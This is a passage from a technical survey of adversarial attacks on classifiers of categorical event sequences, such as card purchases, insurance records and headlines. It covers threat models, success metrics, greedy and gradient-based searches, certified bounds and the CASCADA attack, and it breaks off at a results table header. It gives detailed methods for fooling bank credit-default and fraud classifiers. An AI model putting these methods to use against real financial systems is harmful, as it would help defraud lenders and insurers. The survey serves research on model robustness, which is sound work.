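# Adversarial attacks on classifiers of categorical event sequences, and whether they transfer between domains

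## Categorical event sequences and what counts as an attack on their classifiers

A categorical event sequence is an ordered list of events in which each event takes its values from finite sets. Examples include a cardholder's purchases, a patient's clinic visits and the words of a sentence. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online platforms train classifiers on these sequences to estimate whether a borrower will default, whether an insurance claim is fraudulent or what a post is about. An adversarial example is a sequence changed slightly so that the classifier's answer changes but the correct answer does not. An adversarial attack is a method for finding such a sequence. Research on these attacks began with images and moved to text. Since about 2020, a smaller body of work has applied much the same methods to bank and medical records. Researchers in this area often claim that the methods work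 across domains, which can mean several things that each need separate evidence.

### Purchases, visits and words as tokens

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, turned each card payment into a token, the unit that the model takes as input. In the token 4814_1030_3, the first number is the merchant category code, which identifies the kind of business (4814 is telecommunication services). The second is the bank's code for the type of transaction. The third is the amount, sorted into ten equal-sized bins from 0 for the smallest tenth of payments to 9 for the largest, so this payment was larger than roughly 30% of those in the data. Each customer in the dataset is represented by three days of tokens, about ten on average. The exact amount is not recorded, so two quite different phone bills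 can produce the same token.

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,000 merchant codes exist, so the vocabulary of a bank model is small compared with that of English.

In a hospital record, each event is a short list of codes. Under ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diagnoses, one visit might read I10, E11 (high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes) and the next E11, N18 (type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease). A headline such as "nokia plots enterprise move" is a sequence of four tokens. Purchases differ from both because neighbouring transactions may have no logical connection, as Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*. In a headline, each word limits which words are likely to come next.

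The classifiers in this literature predict the topic of a headline, the sentiment of a review, insurance fraud, a customer's age group or gender, and whether a customer will leave the bank or default on a loan. Some are weak even without an attack. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2020) reports target-model accuracy of 87% on news topics but 46% on four age groups. Its insurance-fraud model reaches 99%, but only 1.5% of the patients are frauds, so a model that labelled every patient honest would reach 98.5%.

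### From tokens to a score

A classifier cannot do arithmetic on the string 4814_1030_3, so it first looks up an embedding, a learned vector for that token. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) describe a typical credit-default model in *Designing an attack-defense game*. Each feature of a purchase (merchant code, amount bin, hour, day of the week and so on) has its own embedding, and the model joins these into one vector per purchase. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a kind of recurrent network, then processes 300 purchases in order. At each step, it combines the next purchase with its hidden state, a vector that summarizes the purchases so far, to compute a new hidden state. A last layer converts the result into a probability of default. A transformer recomputes each token's vector as a weighted mixture of all the other tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the tokens, instead of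 keeping a running summary. It repeats this over several layers and ends with the same kind of final layer. Both designs come from language processing, and people who model event sequences mostly borrow them with small changes.

### Why the image attack does not carry over

The standard attack on an image classifier relies on the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel a tiny step that way:

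$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the error and $\epsilon$ the size of the step. The result is still an image, and if $\epsilon$ is small, nobody can see the difference.

A purchase's merchant code can be fuel or groceries but nothing in between, so the classifier's score has no derivative with respect to it. Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker can compute a gradient in the embedding space and take a step, but the new point will almost never be the embedding of a real token. The attacker then has to move to the nearest real token, which may be the original token or one that affects the score quite differently. Search methods that work around this problem have their own theory.

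The definition of a small change used for images also doesn't suit categorical sequences. Image researchers cap the distance between the original picture and the altered one. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) argues that such caps fail for records with categorical fields because they ignore correlations between fields and the boundaries between categories, and so produce outliers. Sequence researchers count edits instead.

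### What the attacker knows and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the target model, the classifier under attack, and can compute gradients on it. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but can train a substitute model on other data, attack that, and hope the target will also misclassify the changed sequence. Alternatively, the attacker can query the target repeatedly, adjusting the sequence after each answer. Some systems return a probability, but others return only a label, which gives the attacker much less information.

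Attacks described as black-box differ in how much the attacker knows. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) use the term grey-box for an attacker who has, for example, the training data but not the model's parameters. Fursov and colleagues (2020) call their language-model attack black-box, but by that definition it is closer to grey-box, because they trained the target on a whole dataset and the substitute on half of it. In the 2021 bank study, Fursov and colleagues used a stricter split, training the target on 65% of the data and the substitute on the other 35%. The attacker still needs thousands of labelled customer histories from the same bank, whereas an ordinary cardholder has only their own.

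An attacker can query a public website far more easily than a loan desk. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people needed 10.9 queries on average to find a change to a text that flipped its label, while some automated attacks needed thousands. Newer methods try to use fewer queries. *LBA* (2026), for example, presents a text attack for systems that reveal only labels and allow few queries. Most of this work still does not cover a loan applicant who gets one answer per application.

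Attacks also differ in which edits the attacker can make, usually some combination of replacing, inserting and deleting tokens. A spammer can do all three to his own message, but a cardholder cannot remove a purchase from the bank's ledger and in most cases can only add new ones at the end by buying something. Restricting the attacker in this way may not protect the classifier. When Fursov and colleagues (2020) restricted one attack on news headlines to adding words, accuracy still fell by 62 percentage points, the same as without the restriction, although the attack had to change more of each headline. The credit-default competition allowed attackers to change up to ten transactions per client, with amounts inside the normal range for the merchant code.

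How the evaluator enforces such rules can matter more than the rules themselves. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers of single financial records, not sequences, under several protocols. In loan data, the monthly instalment is determined by other terms of the loan, so an attack that changes each field separately produces inconsistent records. When the researchers ran such an attack and discarded the invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 valid records with a flipped prediction remained. When they enforced the instalment calculation during the attack and changed only fields that a borrower controls, they got 2,832.3 with the same budget for changes. A bank relying on the first protocol would have thought its model almost immune. On a dataset of online payments, enforcing validity during the attack raised the number of valid flipped records, but restricting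 the attacker to fields he controls lowered it.

### Four measures of success

Word error rate (WER) is, in most of these studies, the plain number of insertions, deletions and replacements between the original sequence $x$ and the changed one $x'$. Adversarial accuracy is the share of sequences for which the target gives the same answer before and after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. Normalised accuracy drop (NAD) combines the two:

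$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i)\neq C(x'_i)\}}{\mathrm{WER}(x_i,x'_i)}$$

$C$ is the target classifier's prediction, and the numerator is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 otherwise. For example, if an attack changes the prediction for one sequence with one edit, for a second with four edits, and fails on a third, NAD is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42 and adversarial accuracy is one third.

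The fourth measure is the drop in ROC AUC. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. It is popular where positives are rare because accuracy can be misleading there. In the competition data, 4% of clients default, so a model that never predicted default would be 96% accurate but would identify no defaulters.

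All four measures leave things out, and they sometimes conflict. WER counts every edit equally, so swapping one grocery shop for a similar one adds as much as swapping it for a casino. One edit also changes a large part of a six-word headline but very little of a sequence of 300 purchases. The name "adversarial accuracy" is misleading. Fursov and colleagues (2021) describe it as the rate of correct classification after the attack, but their formula compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the true label. One of their age-group models is right 56% of the time, so an attack can count as successful when it changes a wrong prediction to the right one.

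NAD falls steeply as an attack makes more edits. On the credit-default data in the same study, an FGSM attack that replaced tokens changed 33% of the answers and had a NAD of 0.27, while a variant that appended six purchases changed 56% and had a NAD of 0.10. A bank would surely worry more about the second attack, which changes the answer for more customers and needs no tampering with past records. The first attack's average WER of 8.43 doesn't help in comparing them either. A NAD of 0.27 with 33% of answers changed is possible only if most of the successful changes took about one edit, so the failed attempts must account for the high average.

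Fursov and colleagues (2020) define NAD differently in their paper on embedded sequences, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. They count only sequences that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and they replace 1/WER with $(L-\mathrm{WER})/(L-1)$, where $L$ is the length of the longer of the two sequences. If the three sequences above have ten tokens each and the classifier was right about all of them, the flip with four edits scores 0.67 instead of 0.25, and NAD rises from 0.42 to 0.56.

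ROC AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks customers. If an attack lowered every customer's default score by the same amount, ROC AUC would not change, but borrowers who had been just above the bank's cut-off would get loans. An attack also scores better on this measure if it makes reliable payers look like defaulters, which no reliable payer wants. Zeng and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged cases are real. In one of their card datasets, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent.

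### Judging that the right answer is unchanged

None of these measures checks the second half of the definition, that the right answer stays the same. With text, at least, we can ask people. In one example from Fursov and colleagues (2020), a one-word edit changes "tunisian president" to "nba president" in a headline. The classifier is meant to separate world news from sport, so if it labels the edited headline "sport", it is hard to call that a mistake.

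Early checks with human readers were small but encouraging. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word-substitution attack TextFooler and tested 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. Readers' labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases for one dataset and 85% for the other. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), readers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". When Morris, Lifland and colleagues tightened the attack until readers did agree, and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Preserving meaning is a stricter test than the definition requires, though, because a review can lose much of its sense and still be plainly negative.

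The largest of these reader studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to label reviews. They labeled 88.78% of the originals correctly and 71.86% of the altered versions, a drop of about 17 points. The results varied widely by attack. Readers labeled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was statistically no different from the originals, but only 55.4% of those from BAE and CLARE, where guessing would give 50%. BAE and CLARE both take their replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. The words it proposes fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, as when "dreadful" replaces "delightful".

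By 2026 some researchers were using a language model as the judge. *LBA* uses GPT-4o, which labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. The best attack scored 66.2% on the paper's measure of whether altered reviews kept their meaning. This is cheaper than using 378 people, but it replaces human readers with another classifier.

Researchers have no agreed test of whether an altered purchase history keeps its meaning. Fursov and colleagues (2021) say that semantic similarity is underdeveloped for transactions, and instead check whether altered histories look ordinary, for instance whether a language model trained on purchases assigns them high probability. But another customer's history would also pass that check. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) found no standard measures for records in general and proposed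 seven properties, including closeness to the original, few altered fields and valid values. A record can score well on closeness and validity and still deserve a different classification. The 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives the example of a loan application in which changing "employed" to "unemployed" is a single edit that justifies rejection. *FraudBench*, a year later, still counts valid records that flip the classifier's output, without checking whether the output should have changed.

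Whether a changed prediction counts as a successful attack depends partly on what "the right answer" means. If it is a fact about the customer, such as age, some attacks clearly qualify, because buying two more phone top-ups doesn't change anyone's age. If it is the answer that the record supports, enough edits can turn one person's history into another's, and the classifier is right to change its prediction. The first definition seems fair for age and gender when the attacker only appends real purchases. Default is harder to judge, since a customer who starts spending at casinos may have become a worse risk. If some of the changed predictions in the bank and insurance studies were justified in this way, the published success rates overstate how often the classifier was fooled, by an amount no one has measured.

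## The theory of searching among discrete sequences

An attacker who can make only a few edits has an optimisation problem to solve. For a sequence $x$ whose true class is $y$, the attacker wants the sequence within $k$ edits to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability of $y$:

$$\min_{x'} \; p_y(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{WER}(x, x') \le k$$

With two classes, an attack within $k$ edits exists exactly when this minimum is below one half.

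Checking every candidate sequence quickly becomes impractical as the number of replacements grows. If a customer has 20 purchases, the vocabulary has 400 tokens, and the attacker can make two replacements, there are 190 ways to choose the positions and 399 other tokens for each, which makes about 30 million sequences. With three replacements there are 72 billion. A computer that scored a thousand sequences per second would need about eight hours to check every sequence with two replacements and more than two years for three.

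Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding a sequence that fools a classifier is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. A fast attack that worked on every classifier would also solve the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. But the proof is about the worst case for an attacker, so a bank can't conclude from it that its own model is hard to attack.

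### Greedy search

Greedy search tests every possible replacement of one event, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats the process on the changed sequence. In the example, it makes 20 × 399 = 7,980 tests for the first edit and 19 × 399 = 7,581 for the second, about 15,600 in all. That takes seconds if the attacker has a copy of the model, but it is a lot of queries to send to someone else's system.

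Greedy search can miss edits that work only together. Suppose that changing either the third or the ninth purchase alone does nothing, but changing both raises the probability of the wrong class by 0.5. Changing the fifteenth raises it by 0.1 regardless of the other edits. With a budget of two edits, greedy search changes the fifteenth first and has only one edit left, so it gains 0.1 instead of the possible 0.5.

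Greedy search is provably good when this can't happen. Let $f(S)$ be the highest probability of the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only the positions in the set $S$. The function $f$ is submodular if, for every set $X$ contained in a larger set $Y$ and every position $i$ outside $Y$,

$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y)$$

Under this rule, changing one more position never helps more after other changes than before them. The purchases above break the rule because changing the ninth adds nothing on its own but adds 0.5 once the third has been changed. When the rule holds, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. If the best attack raises the wrong class's score by 0.40, greedy search raises it by at least 0.25. Whether that changes the classifier's answer depends on how large an increase was needed.

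Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. The first is a convolutional network that scores short windows of words with a set of filters, then takes a weighted sum of each filter's highest score. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that no weight in the sum is negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that do not lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases.

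Training does not ensure that a network meets these conditions. ReLU, the most common activation function, is convex, and a trained network normally has weights of both signs. The positive weights also severely limit what the recurrent network in the proof can represent, because each word pushes the output in a fixed direction regardless of context. For example, "not" would have to push the same way in "not good" and "not bad". In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a relative of the GRU) with 512 hidden units, which their proof does not cover.

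### Which classifiers can be attacked

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how nearly it holds. For any set of edits, the measure divides the sum of the gains from making each edit alone by the gain from making them all together. The lowest value of this fraction over all starting points and all sets of edits up to a given size is the submodularity ratio $\gamma$. Greedy search then achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible gain, which is 63% for $\gamma = 1$, 39% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and less than 10% for $\gamma = 0.1$. For the third and ninth purchases the fraction is 0/0.5, so $\gamma = 0$ and the guaranteed share is zero.

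They also derived a lower bound for $\gamma$ from the shape of the classifier's score. The bound is higher when the score curves less and is closer to concave. In this theory, a classifier is "attackable" if a search that needs little computation provably comes close to the best attack. A classifier with a low bound may be just as easy to fool, but the theory doesn't prove it.

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained LSTMs on two kinds of event sequence. The first was records of computer intrusions, each with 20 steps drawn from 1,103 possible actions. The second was the visits of 7,314 patients, coded with 4,130 diagnoses, from which the model predicted heart disease. Forcing the weights to be positive, which makes the problem submodular, reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on intrusions but only from 93.2% to 93.0% on patients. It also made the models easier to attack. A greedy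 search that used gradients to shortlist four candidates at each step needed 1.71 changes per intrusion against the ordinary model and 1.01 against the constrained one. For patients, it needed 1.92 and 1.44.

This agrees with the theory, but smoothness was evidently not the only thing that mattered. When the researchers made a less smooth model by overwriting strongly negative weights with random positive ones, the same search needed more changes on the patient data (2.96) and slightly fewer on the intrusion data (1.57).

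With up to an hour to run, full greedy search always fooled the ordinary model on both datasets, and it needed one change per record. For a single edit, greedy search is the same as trying every possible edit, so submodularity does not explain its success here. Wang and colleagues also did not require the changed records to stay plausible. An added diagnosis may be a real reason to predict heart disease.

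Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, called the requirement of non-negative weights unrealistic and derived a bound for any classifier that is smooth enough, stated in terms of the gap in probability between the true class and its nearest rival. Even with $\gamma = 1$, and a best possible attack that just reaches a tie, the bound allows greedy search to stop well short of a flip, with the true class 37 percentage points ahead (68% against 32% if there are two classes).

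In their experiments, greedy search did far better than that. They attacked six detectors of false political statements, changing at most 10% of the words, and the accuracy of the most resistant detector fell from about 60% to 20%. Greedy search also destroyed the accuracy of a model that predicts the next entry in a server log, but there the attacker could make a large change, altering five of the ten entries the model reads.

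In these experiments, Orsini and colleagues also ran a version of their full greedy search that tests only a random sample of positions at each step. This version has a weaker guarantee, but it reduced accuracy further than the full search did on all six detectors, probably because of the limit of 1,000 seconds per text. The full search reconsiders every subset of its earlier edits before adding another, so the work roughly doubles with each edit. By their formula, ten edits to the 20-purchase history would take about 4.9 million queries, compared with about 62,000 for the plain greedy search described above.

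Their least demanding method needs about 8,000. It treats the choice of position as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying every position once and then returning mostly to those that have given the best results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. On the false statements, it did somewhat less damage than the other two methods.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

If the attacker has the model's parameters, there is a much cheaper way to rank replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient. Their formula is written for one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. For a model that looks up embeddings, the chain rule turns it into

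$$\text{estimated rise in error} = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

Here $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_b$ is the embedding of the candidate, and $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the embedding at that position.

Suppose $g = (0.5, -1)$ and the current token is at $(1, 1)$. A candidate at $(2, 1)$ differs from it by $(1, 0)$ and scores 0.5. A candidate at $(1, -1)$ differs by $(0, -2)$ and scores 2, so the attacker picks the second. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all 7,980 single replacements in the 20-purchase example.

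The estimate assumes that the error keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the new token. Say the error near the current token, at coordinates $(u, v)$, is really

$$0.5(u - 1) - (v - 1) - 0.75(v - 1)^2$$

plus a constant. Its gradient at $(1, 1)$ is the same $(0.5, -1)$. Moving to $(2, 1)$ raises the error by 0.5, as predicted. Moving to $(1, -1)$ changes it by 2 − 3 = −1, so the swap with the higher score makes the classifier surer of the right answer. In general, the mistake in the estimate can grow with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. The candidate at $(1, -1)$ is twice as far away as the other, so its estimate can be wrong by four times as much.

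Lei and colleagues give two reasons why this happens with real text: functions such as ReLU have kinks, and the embeddings of synonyms are often far apart. When they attacked the convolutional network with up to 20% of words replaceable, choosing replacements by the first-order estimate alone flipped the labels of 12.8% of news articles, and ordinary greedy search flipped 28.4%. Their method used the gradient only to choose which five words to work on, then ran the classifier on the combinations of replacements. It flipped 45.4% in about a fifth of the time greedy search took. The three methods ranked in the same order on spam and restaurant reviews. Their method probably beat greedy search because it changes several words at once, so it can find edits that work only together.

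HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts as candidates. Against a character-level news classifier, it succeeded on more than 90% of texts even when the classifier had to be 90% confident in the wrong answer. To reach 50% confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Against a word-level film-review classifier, the same method produced only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the model had labelled correctly. Ebrahimi and colleagues had required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and close to it in the embedding space. The gradient estimates the effect of a swap most reliably when the words are this close, but such swaps also tend to change the score least.

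### Probabilities in place of tokens

Another way to use gradients is to stop choosing tokens until the end. The attacker gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities, which can change smoothly. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, keep a table $\Theta$ with one row per position and one column per token, where a larger entry makes the token more likely. To obtain a gradient, they draw weights from the Gumbel-softmax distribution:

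$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + G_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + G_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Each $G_{ij}$ is random noise, computed as $-\ln(-\ln r)$ from a number $r$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The formula assigns a weight to every token, and the classifier receives the weighted average of their embeddings. Taking the token with the largest $\Theta + G$ in each row would sample exactly from the probabilities in the table, but that operation has no useful gradient.

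The temperature $T$ sets how close this average is to a single token. For three tokens with $\Theta + G$ equal to 2, 1 and 0, the weights at $T = 1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T = 10$ they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, a blend that corresponds to no real word or purchase. At $T = 0.1$ the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight, so the blend is almost a real token, but the gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for a few. A high temperature gives steady gradients, but for inputs that the classifier will never receive in use, so attackers have to choose a temperature in between.

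The straight-through gradient lets the attacker give the classifier discrete tokens and still compute a gradient. On the forward pass, the attacker rounds the weights on the candidate tokens, so the classifier receives only one of them. On the backward pass, the attacker computes the gradient as if there had been no rounding and adjusts the probabilities of all the candidates. This gradient is not exact, since it mixes the classifier's response to one input with the slope of another, but it often works well enough. DILMA, the language-model attack by Fursov and colleagues, relies on Gumbel-softmax.

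Guo and colleagues add two terms to the objective, one that penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability and one that penalises changes of meaning. They then draw real sequences from the finished table. Some of these fail because the optimisation used blends, so they keep drawing until the classifier errs or they reach a maximum number of tries. The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer, from 95.1% to 2.5% on news topics, and that of XLM, another transformer, from 87.6% to 0.1% on film reviews. These results are for an attacker who has the parameters and can check every draw against the model.

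A probability table has no definite number of edits, so that number is hard to limit directly. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) present a method meant for any categorical data. They add up $-\ln q_i$ over the positions, where $q_i$ is the probability that position $i$ keeps its original token, and penalise the table when the total exceeds a limit. Since $-\ln q$ is never smaller than $1 - q$, the total is at least the expected number of edits. Keeping the total within the limit therefore keeps the expected number within it too, but individual draws can still exceed it. If each of 20 purchases keeps its token with probability 0.95, the expected number of edits is one, but 7.5% of the draws have three or more.

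Both methods also draw each position independently. If either of two edits would be enough and the table gives each a probability of one half, a quarter of the draws contain both edits and another quarter contain neither. A good table therefore has to concentrate its probability on one of the two edits.

Xu and colleagues compare how much computation their attack and older searches need. Greedy search needs more as the vocabulary and the number of edits grow, but their attack's computation depends only on how many steps and samples the attacker chooses. Their attack can also process many sequences at once, which makes adversarial training practical. However, it lacks a guarantee like the one for greedy search. The objective can have many local maxima, and an attacker who reaches one doesn't learn whether there is a higher one.

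### Certified bounds

A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that no permitted combination of up to $k$ replacements changes the classifier's prediction for a particular input.

For a simple enough classifier, arithmetic can prove whether a given number of replacements could change the answer. Suppose a model adds up one number per token and labels a sequence "honest" when the total is positive. One claim has a total of 1.0, and the most harmful permitted replacements at its positions would subtract 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and smaller amounts. Two replacements can subtract at most 0.9, which leaves the total positive, but three can subtract 1.1, which is enough to change the label.

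In a deep network, the effect of replacing one token depends on which others are replaced, so methods usually bound the combined effect. Interval bound propagation draws a box around the embeddings of all permitted tokens at each position and computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value the network could produce from points inside the boxes. If the lowest score in the range for the current answer is above the highest score in the range for every other answer, no permitted substitution can change the answer. The boxes also contain points that match no token, and the ranges widen with every layer, so the method cannot certify many safe inputs. Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Its certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original model, and holds only with a chosen statistical confidence.

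Some searches give each edit a weight and can find the successful attack with the lowest total weight, so any attack with a lower total must fail. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats permitted edits as weighted steps through a graph and searches it with A\*, the algorithm that route planners use. A\* needs an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high. The paper derives this estimate from the classifier's robustness to continuous changes, so the method works only where that robustness is computable. The paper applies the method to a Twitter bot detector.

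Greedy search can also certify that an input is safe if $\gamma$ is known. If it achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best gain, then the best gain is at most the greedy gain divided by that fraction. For example, if greedy search raises the wrong class by 0.10 and a flip needs 0.30, then with $\gamma = 1$ no attack can gain more than 0.16, so the input is safe. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the bound rises to 0.55, which is too high to rule out a flip. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) reported in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* that greedy exploration can certify any classifier that meets a mild smoothness condition. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) used a metric that needs less computation because it evaluates how sensitive a classifier is to each feature without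 running any attack. The metric is useful for comparing models but does not prove that an input is safe.

The greedy guarantees are hard for a bank to apply to a trained model because they depend on $\gamma$. The exact value of $\gamma$ is a minimum over all combinations of edits up to a given size, so computing it is no easier than the search that greedy methods were meant to avoid. A bound derived from the network's smoothness is easier to obtain, but smoothness only means that the curvature is finite. If the curvature is large, the guarantee can be too close to zero to be useful.

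A certificate from interval bounds avoids this problem, but it covers only one record, one set of weights and one list of permitted replacements, so the bank has to start again when it retrains the model. A certified answer can also be wrong. If the age-group model that was right 46% of the time were stable enough, most of its mistakes would be certified along with its correct answers. The list of replacements also has to match what attackers really do. If a bank proved its default model safe against any two replacements among 300 purchases, the proof would not cover a customer who buys two more things, which is the one edit that every cardholder can make.

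## One attack method tested on text, bank and medical data

Greedy search and HotFlip rank replacements by their effect on the classifier's score. Neither method ensures that the altered sequence stays plausible unless the attacker adds further rules. In 2020, Fursov and colleagues instead trained a neural network on ordinary sequences from a domain, so that it would produce realistic ones, and then steered its output towards sequences the classifier would get wrong.

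One research group published two attacks on event-sequence classifiers in separate studies. CASCADA alters the vector that represents a whole sequence and converts the result back into tokens. DILMA adjusts a masked language model until it produces tokens that mislead the classifier. Both studies used text, card transactions and health-insurance records, so they are an early test of whether one method can work in all three domains.

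### Random steps in the embedding space

CASCADA and two simpler attacks in the same study use an encoder-decoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns a sequence $x$ into a vector $z$, and the decoder turns a vector back into a sequence. The researchers trained the pair, without labels, to restore sequences they had damaged by swapping two tokens or by deleting, replacing or inserting one at random. The decoder can also copy tokens directly from the input, so it tends to reproduce the original if the vector is unchanged. If an attacker changes the vector slightly, the decoder should produce a slightly different sequence that still resembles the headlines or purchase histories it was trained on.

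Each attack produced 100 candidates per sequence. The attacker kept the candidate that changed the classifier's answer with the fewest edits. If none changed it, the attacker kept the one that lowered the original class's score the most.

The simplest attack, called a random walk, adds random noise to the original vector and decodes the result. Each new candidate starts from the original vector rather than the previous candidate, so the attack is not a random walk in the usual sense.

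The second attack uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a space in random steps and accept or reject each step by a rule. From the current vector $z$, the attacker proposes $z' = z + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and decodes it. Let $w$ be the number of edits between the sequences decoded from $z$ and $z'$, $c_0$ the label of the original sequence and $c$ the label of the new one, with both labels either 0 or 1. The attacker computes

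$$\alpha = \exp\left(-\frac{w}{\sigma_{wer}} + \frac{c_0 - c - 1}{\sigma_{class}}\right)$$

and draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $u$, he stays at $z$, and otherwise he moves to $z'$. The constants $\sigma_{wer}$ and $\sigma_{class}$ set how heavily the rule penalises edits and unchanged labels.

Suppose $\sigma_{wer} = 2$, $\sigma_{class} = 1$ and the original label is 1. A step that makes one edit and changes the label to 0 has $\alpha = e^{-0.5}$, so the attacker accepts it 61% of the time. The acceptance rate falls to 22% if the edit does not change the label, and to 14% if the step changes the label but makes four edits.

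As printed, this rule works as intended only for sequences whose original label is 1. If the original label is 0, the second term is $-1/\sigma_{class}$ when the label stays the same and $-2/\sigma_{class}$ when it changes, so the rule favours sequences that don't change the label. The edit penalty compares each sequence with the previous one, not with the original. A step and its reverse have the same edit distance, so the penalty discourages long steps but doesn't push the sequence back towards the original. That may be why the MCMC attack rewrote around 70% of the tokens or more on three of the four datasets.

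### CASCADA and the learned edit distance

Both of these attacks have to run the decoder at every step, which is slow. CASCADA postpones decoding and uses gradient descent to find a vector $z$ that minimises

$$C_s(z) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{WER}_{deep}(z, z_0)$$

Here $z_0$ is the original vector, $C_s(z)$ is the probability of the original class according to a substitute classifier that reads vectors directly, $\mathrm{WER}_{deep}$ is an estimate of the edit distance, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that distance. Suppose the substitute assigns the original class a probability of 0.9 at $z_0$, and another vector lowers this to 0.4 at an estimated distance of 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$ the objective falls from 0.9 to 0.7, so the change is worthwhile, but with $\lambda = 2$ it rises to 1.0, so the attacker does better by leaving the sequence unchanged.

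The edit distance has to be an estimate because a count of edits has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict it, a technique known as Deep Levenshtein after the usual name for edit distance. They used about two million examples, in which some pairs were a sequence and its damaged copy and others were different sequences from the training data. For each pair, they computed a similarity score

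$$\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{WER}(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

and trained a network $M$, which turns each sequence into a vector, so that $\frac{1}{2}(\cos(M(x), M(y)) + 1)$ would come close to it. For example, two six-word headlines that differ in one word have a similarity of 0.83, so the cosine between their vectors should be 0.67.

The network's mean error was 0.15, or about one word in a six-word headline if the error is on the same scale from 0 to 1. CASCADA can therefore distinguish a light edit from a rewrite, but probably not one edit from two. The attacker can still count the real edits after decoding the candidates, so the error affects which candidates he generates more than which one he picks.

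### Results against a simple classifier

The target in the main experiment was a logistic regression, which adds up one weighted number per feature. Its features were TF-IDF scores, which measure how often a token occurs in a sequence and give rare tokens more weight. The substitute used to make the altered sequences was an LSTM, a very different kind of model from the one they had to fool.

In the table, log perplexity measures how improbable the altered sequence is under a language model, so a lower value means a more ordinary sequence. NAD is the version that counts only sequences the target had labelled correctly and gives partial credit based on sequence length.

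| Dataset | Attack | Fall in ROC AUC | Fall in accuracy | WER divided by length | Log perplexity | NAD |
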